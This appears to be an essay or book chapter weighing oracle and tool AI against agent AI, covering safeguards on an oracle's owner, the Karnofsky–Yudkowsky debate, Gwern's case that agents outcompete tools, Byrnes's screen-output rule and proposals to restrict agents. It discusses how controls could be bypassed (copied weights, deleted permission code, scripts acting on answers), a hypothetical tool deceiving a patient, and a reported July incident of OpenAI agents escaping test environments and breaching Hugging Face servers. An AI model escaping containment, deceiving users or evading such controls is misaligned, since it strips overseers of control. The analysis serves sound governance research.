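The owner may be a greater danger than any customer. The first owner of a very capable oracle could ask which shares will rise, where a rival's computers are vulnerable and which message would win an election. Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence* (quoted in Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, 2016) that such an oracle could give its operator a "decisive strategic advantage" even if it worked as intended. He thinks it could matter a great deal who decides which questions to ask, in what order, and how to share the answers.

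In 2012, Armstrong and his co-authors suggested publishing questions in advance and requiring a supermajority to approve them, as safeguards. Suppose a board of nine controls the oracle and each member independently has a 10% chance of being corrupt. If five votes are enough to approve a question, the chance that corrupt members can do so by themselves is about one in 1,100. If approval takes seven votes, the chance falls to about one in 330,000. These figures depend on the members being independent, which they would not be if one president had appointed them all.

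The supermajority also makes it easier to block good questions. Three members could stop any question, and the chance that at least three are corrupt is about 5%. That risk seems acceptable for a board that meets monthly to choose research questions, but less so in an emergency.

Publishing questions in advance would let outsiders object to a question such as "How can the ruling party win every future election?" before anyone learned the answer. But some good questions are dangerous to publish. If a published question described a suspected flaw in a hospital's software, criminals would know where to look. In such cases, the board could show the question to a few outside reviewers and publish it after the hospital had fixed the flaw.

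Neither safeguard works if the owner can ignore it. The board would need physical control, for example through a machine that accepts a question only when seven members enter their keys. Anyone who copied the model onto another computer could question it without the keys.

Bengio told Wiblin that he now thinks a small group is more likely to use AI to seize power than people are to lose control of AI by accident, partly because he believes he has found a way to prevent accidental loss of control. He would like countries to agree to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits, and not use it to dominate others. An honest oracle would make it easier to develop AI safely, but it would do nothing to enforce the other two commitments.

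### The debate over tool AI

Many companies will choose whether to build an oracle or an agent. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that the safer choice was also the natural one. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), a forum post, reproduces this part of his critique of Yudkowsky's research institute.

Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver to decide. An agent and a tool both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but the agent carries it out, while the tool explains it to the user. He distinguishes a tool from the usual idea of an oracle, which he describes as an agent trapped in a box. A tool has no motive to trick anyone, so it doesn't need a box. Since nearly all software could run this way, he expected very advanced AI to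 do so too.

Yudkowsky replied the same year that explaining a plan is much harder than it sounds. A plan better than anything people could invent may be impossible for them to understand, so the system needs a standard for choosing what to tell them. If the standard is that users end up with accurate beliefs, the system could tell a patient who wants the cheapest way to be rid of a disease that death is certain. The patient then despairs and dies, which makes the statement true and costs nothing. Yudkowsky also pointed out that most software doesn't make suggestions. For example, a car adjusts its fuel mixture without asking the driver.

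A user's approval adds no safety if the user doesn't understand the plan. A commenter on Karnofsky's critique illustrated this with a joke in which a tool displays "press Enter for achieving peace", the user presses it, and two years later only crickets are left. Drivers can judge a route on a map at a glance, so the map example makes tools look safer than they would be for complicated plans.

Karnofsky had also heard the objection that people would build agents anyway to gain power over their rivals. He answered that anyone reckless enough to do so would also ignore theories about how to make agents safe, so the remedy was to stop such people from launching agents. This is a fair answer to Yudkowsky's institute, which was working on such theories, but in giving it Karnofsky concedes that tools alone would not remove the danger.

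### Why agents outperform tools

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, gives two reasons to expect agents to outcompete oracles. One is economic, because a person who has to approve or carry out every step soon becomes the slowest part of the process. Suppose an oracle takes an hour to choose a step and a person takes another hour to carry it out. An oracle that thinks 100 times faster cuts the total from 120 minutes to just over 60. An agent that does both jobs 100 times faster needs just over a minute.

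People may also start to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", human players took advice from chess programs, and at first the two together played better than either alone. By about 2007, according to Gwern, players increasingly lost because of human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern's other reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which examples to study, how long to think about a problem and which experiment to run next. The Go program AlphaGo learned to play at a professional level by predicting the moves in human games, but became superhuman only after playing against itself. Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool. The agent can match the tool by only answering questions when actions don't help, and do better by acting when they do.

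The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. It also covers only performance, so a buyer may still prefer a tool because an agent could do harm. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of disasters may slow or stop the spread of agents, but expects the pressure to remain. That pressure is weakest where the buyer wants the limit itself. Rival governments, for instance, would not want an AI treaty inspector to do more than answer questions.

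Gwern also disputes Karnofsky's main example, Google Maps. Many drivers follow its suggestions, which affects the traffic it predicts, and Google presumably tests changes to see which ones increase use. A system that tries different outputs and keeps those with the best effects behaves like an agent, even if its only output is a map.

Gwern summarises Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) as arguing that narrow tools will prevail economically despite the advantages of agency.

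### A rule that AI may only answer questions

If competition favours agents, people could agree not to build them. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* (2019) that such an agreement would be easier to keep than the alternatives. He assumed that someone had worked out how to build an honest oracle, and asked only whether competition would make the oracle pointless.

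Byrnes thinks people will have to agree to stop somewhere, because every safe design will have a more powerful and less safe rival. Oracles seem like a good place to stop, in his view, because they could already help people invent technology and make better decisions. They also allow a simple rule: "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI about as capable as people at nearly everything. An outside inspector might be able to check whether developers follow this rule. If the rule instead allowed agents with a "low impact", inspectors and companies would argue endlessly about what counted as low.

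He also thought a rogue employee could easily delete the code that makes a careful agent ask permission, while turning an oracle into an agent would take more work, though he wasn't sure how much. If oracles weren't capable enough, people could ask them how to build better oracles or a safe agent, then make the changes themselves.

In 2022, Byrnes added a note that the post contains errors and doesn't reflect his current thinking. He didn't list the errors, but some of his arguments clearly hold up better than others. The technical barrier now looks very low, because a program that repeats the four steps described earlier can be short. The suggestion that oracles could design a safe agent has the problem that people may be unable to check the design.

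The simple rule is still his best argument, but it has to cover customers as well as the machine, because a second program can read the oracle's answers off a screen and carry them out. The rule also can't work if developers publish the model's weights, because anyone could then run an unrestricted copy. It is most practical for a model that stays in one guarded building and answers a small number of known users.

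One commenter asked whether a phone assistant that reports the weather becomes an agent if it can also call an ambulance. Byrnes said it does, but he would have allowed narrow automated systems and was unsure where to draw that line. Another commenter expected companies to insist that each profitable upgrade was still narrow, and doubted that keeping a person in charge would mean much in practice. An official who had to approve 1,000 recommendations in an eight-hour day would have about 29 seconds for each.

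### What companies built

Gwern's economic prediction has come true. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) reports that major companies informally named 2025 the "year of the agent". By late 2026 the leading AI products could write and run code, use websites and carry out research, like the OpenAI and Anthropic agents discussed earlier. Karnofsky had wrongly expected advanced AI to run mostly as a tool.

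The prediction about intelligence was less accurate. Language models gained much of their general ability by learning to predict a fixed collection of text, without acting in the world. So very capable tools were possible, as Karnofsky had said, but developers could then train the same models to act. In a later addition to his essay, Gwern writes that the danger of agents arising inside tools had seemed mostly theoretical to him until he saw how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after only learning to predict text.

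### Proposals to restrict agents

Several people have responded by asking for limits on what companies may build. In his 2026 conference talk, *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio called non-agentic AI the safer path. Aguirre would let companies build powerful tools but stop them from combining high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He wants governments to cap the computing power used to train and run AI. He would also impose strict liability on systems with all three properties, so developers would pay for any harm even if they had been careful. Developers of more limited systems would get some protection from liability.

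Liability would directly address the economic pressure to build agents. Suppose an agent would earn a company $100 million a year more than a tool, but has a 1% chance each year of causing $20 billion of damage. Under strict liability, the agent's expected damages are $200 million a year, so the tool is more profitable. But a company worth $5 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $50 million a year, and it would still choose the agent unless the law also required it to buy insurance. The law would also have to cover customers, because a general, superhuman tool lacks only autonomy, and a customer can write a program that adds it.

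In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed limiting AI by capability, through a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. According to the news site Forkast, Sanders introduced the bill with Representative Greg Casar, and it covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognition across broad domains, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The pause would last until a new federal agency set safety rules, and individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

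This definition makes no exception for systems that only answer questions. The bill would therefore stop people from converting a superintelligent oracle into an agent, but only by ruling out the oracle as well. Its supporters cite an incident in July in which, Forkast reports, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents escaped their test environments and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response to the same breach, an opinion piece on the news site Common Dreams supports the bill's aim but calls for Congress to limit what agents may do as well as how intelligent they may be. That approach would accept that agents will remain in use and restrict their permissions individually.

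Critics of Bengio's proposal doubt that it would be as safe in practice as in theory, and think it may arrive too late to matter. Wiblin asked why companies were not investing heavily in the design if, as Bengio believes, it could be more capable than current AI. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that companies were too busy competing to try a different approach. Wiblin suggested that a company that moved a fifth of its staff to the project would fall behind its main rival if the project failed. LawZero had raised about $35 million by the time of the interview, but training a leading model with its method would cost billions.
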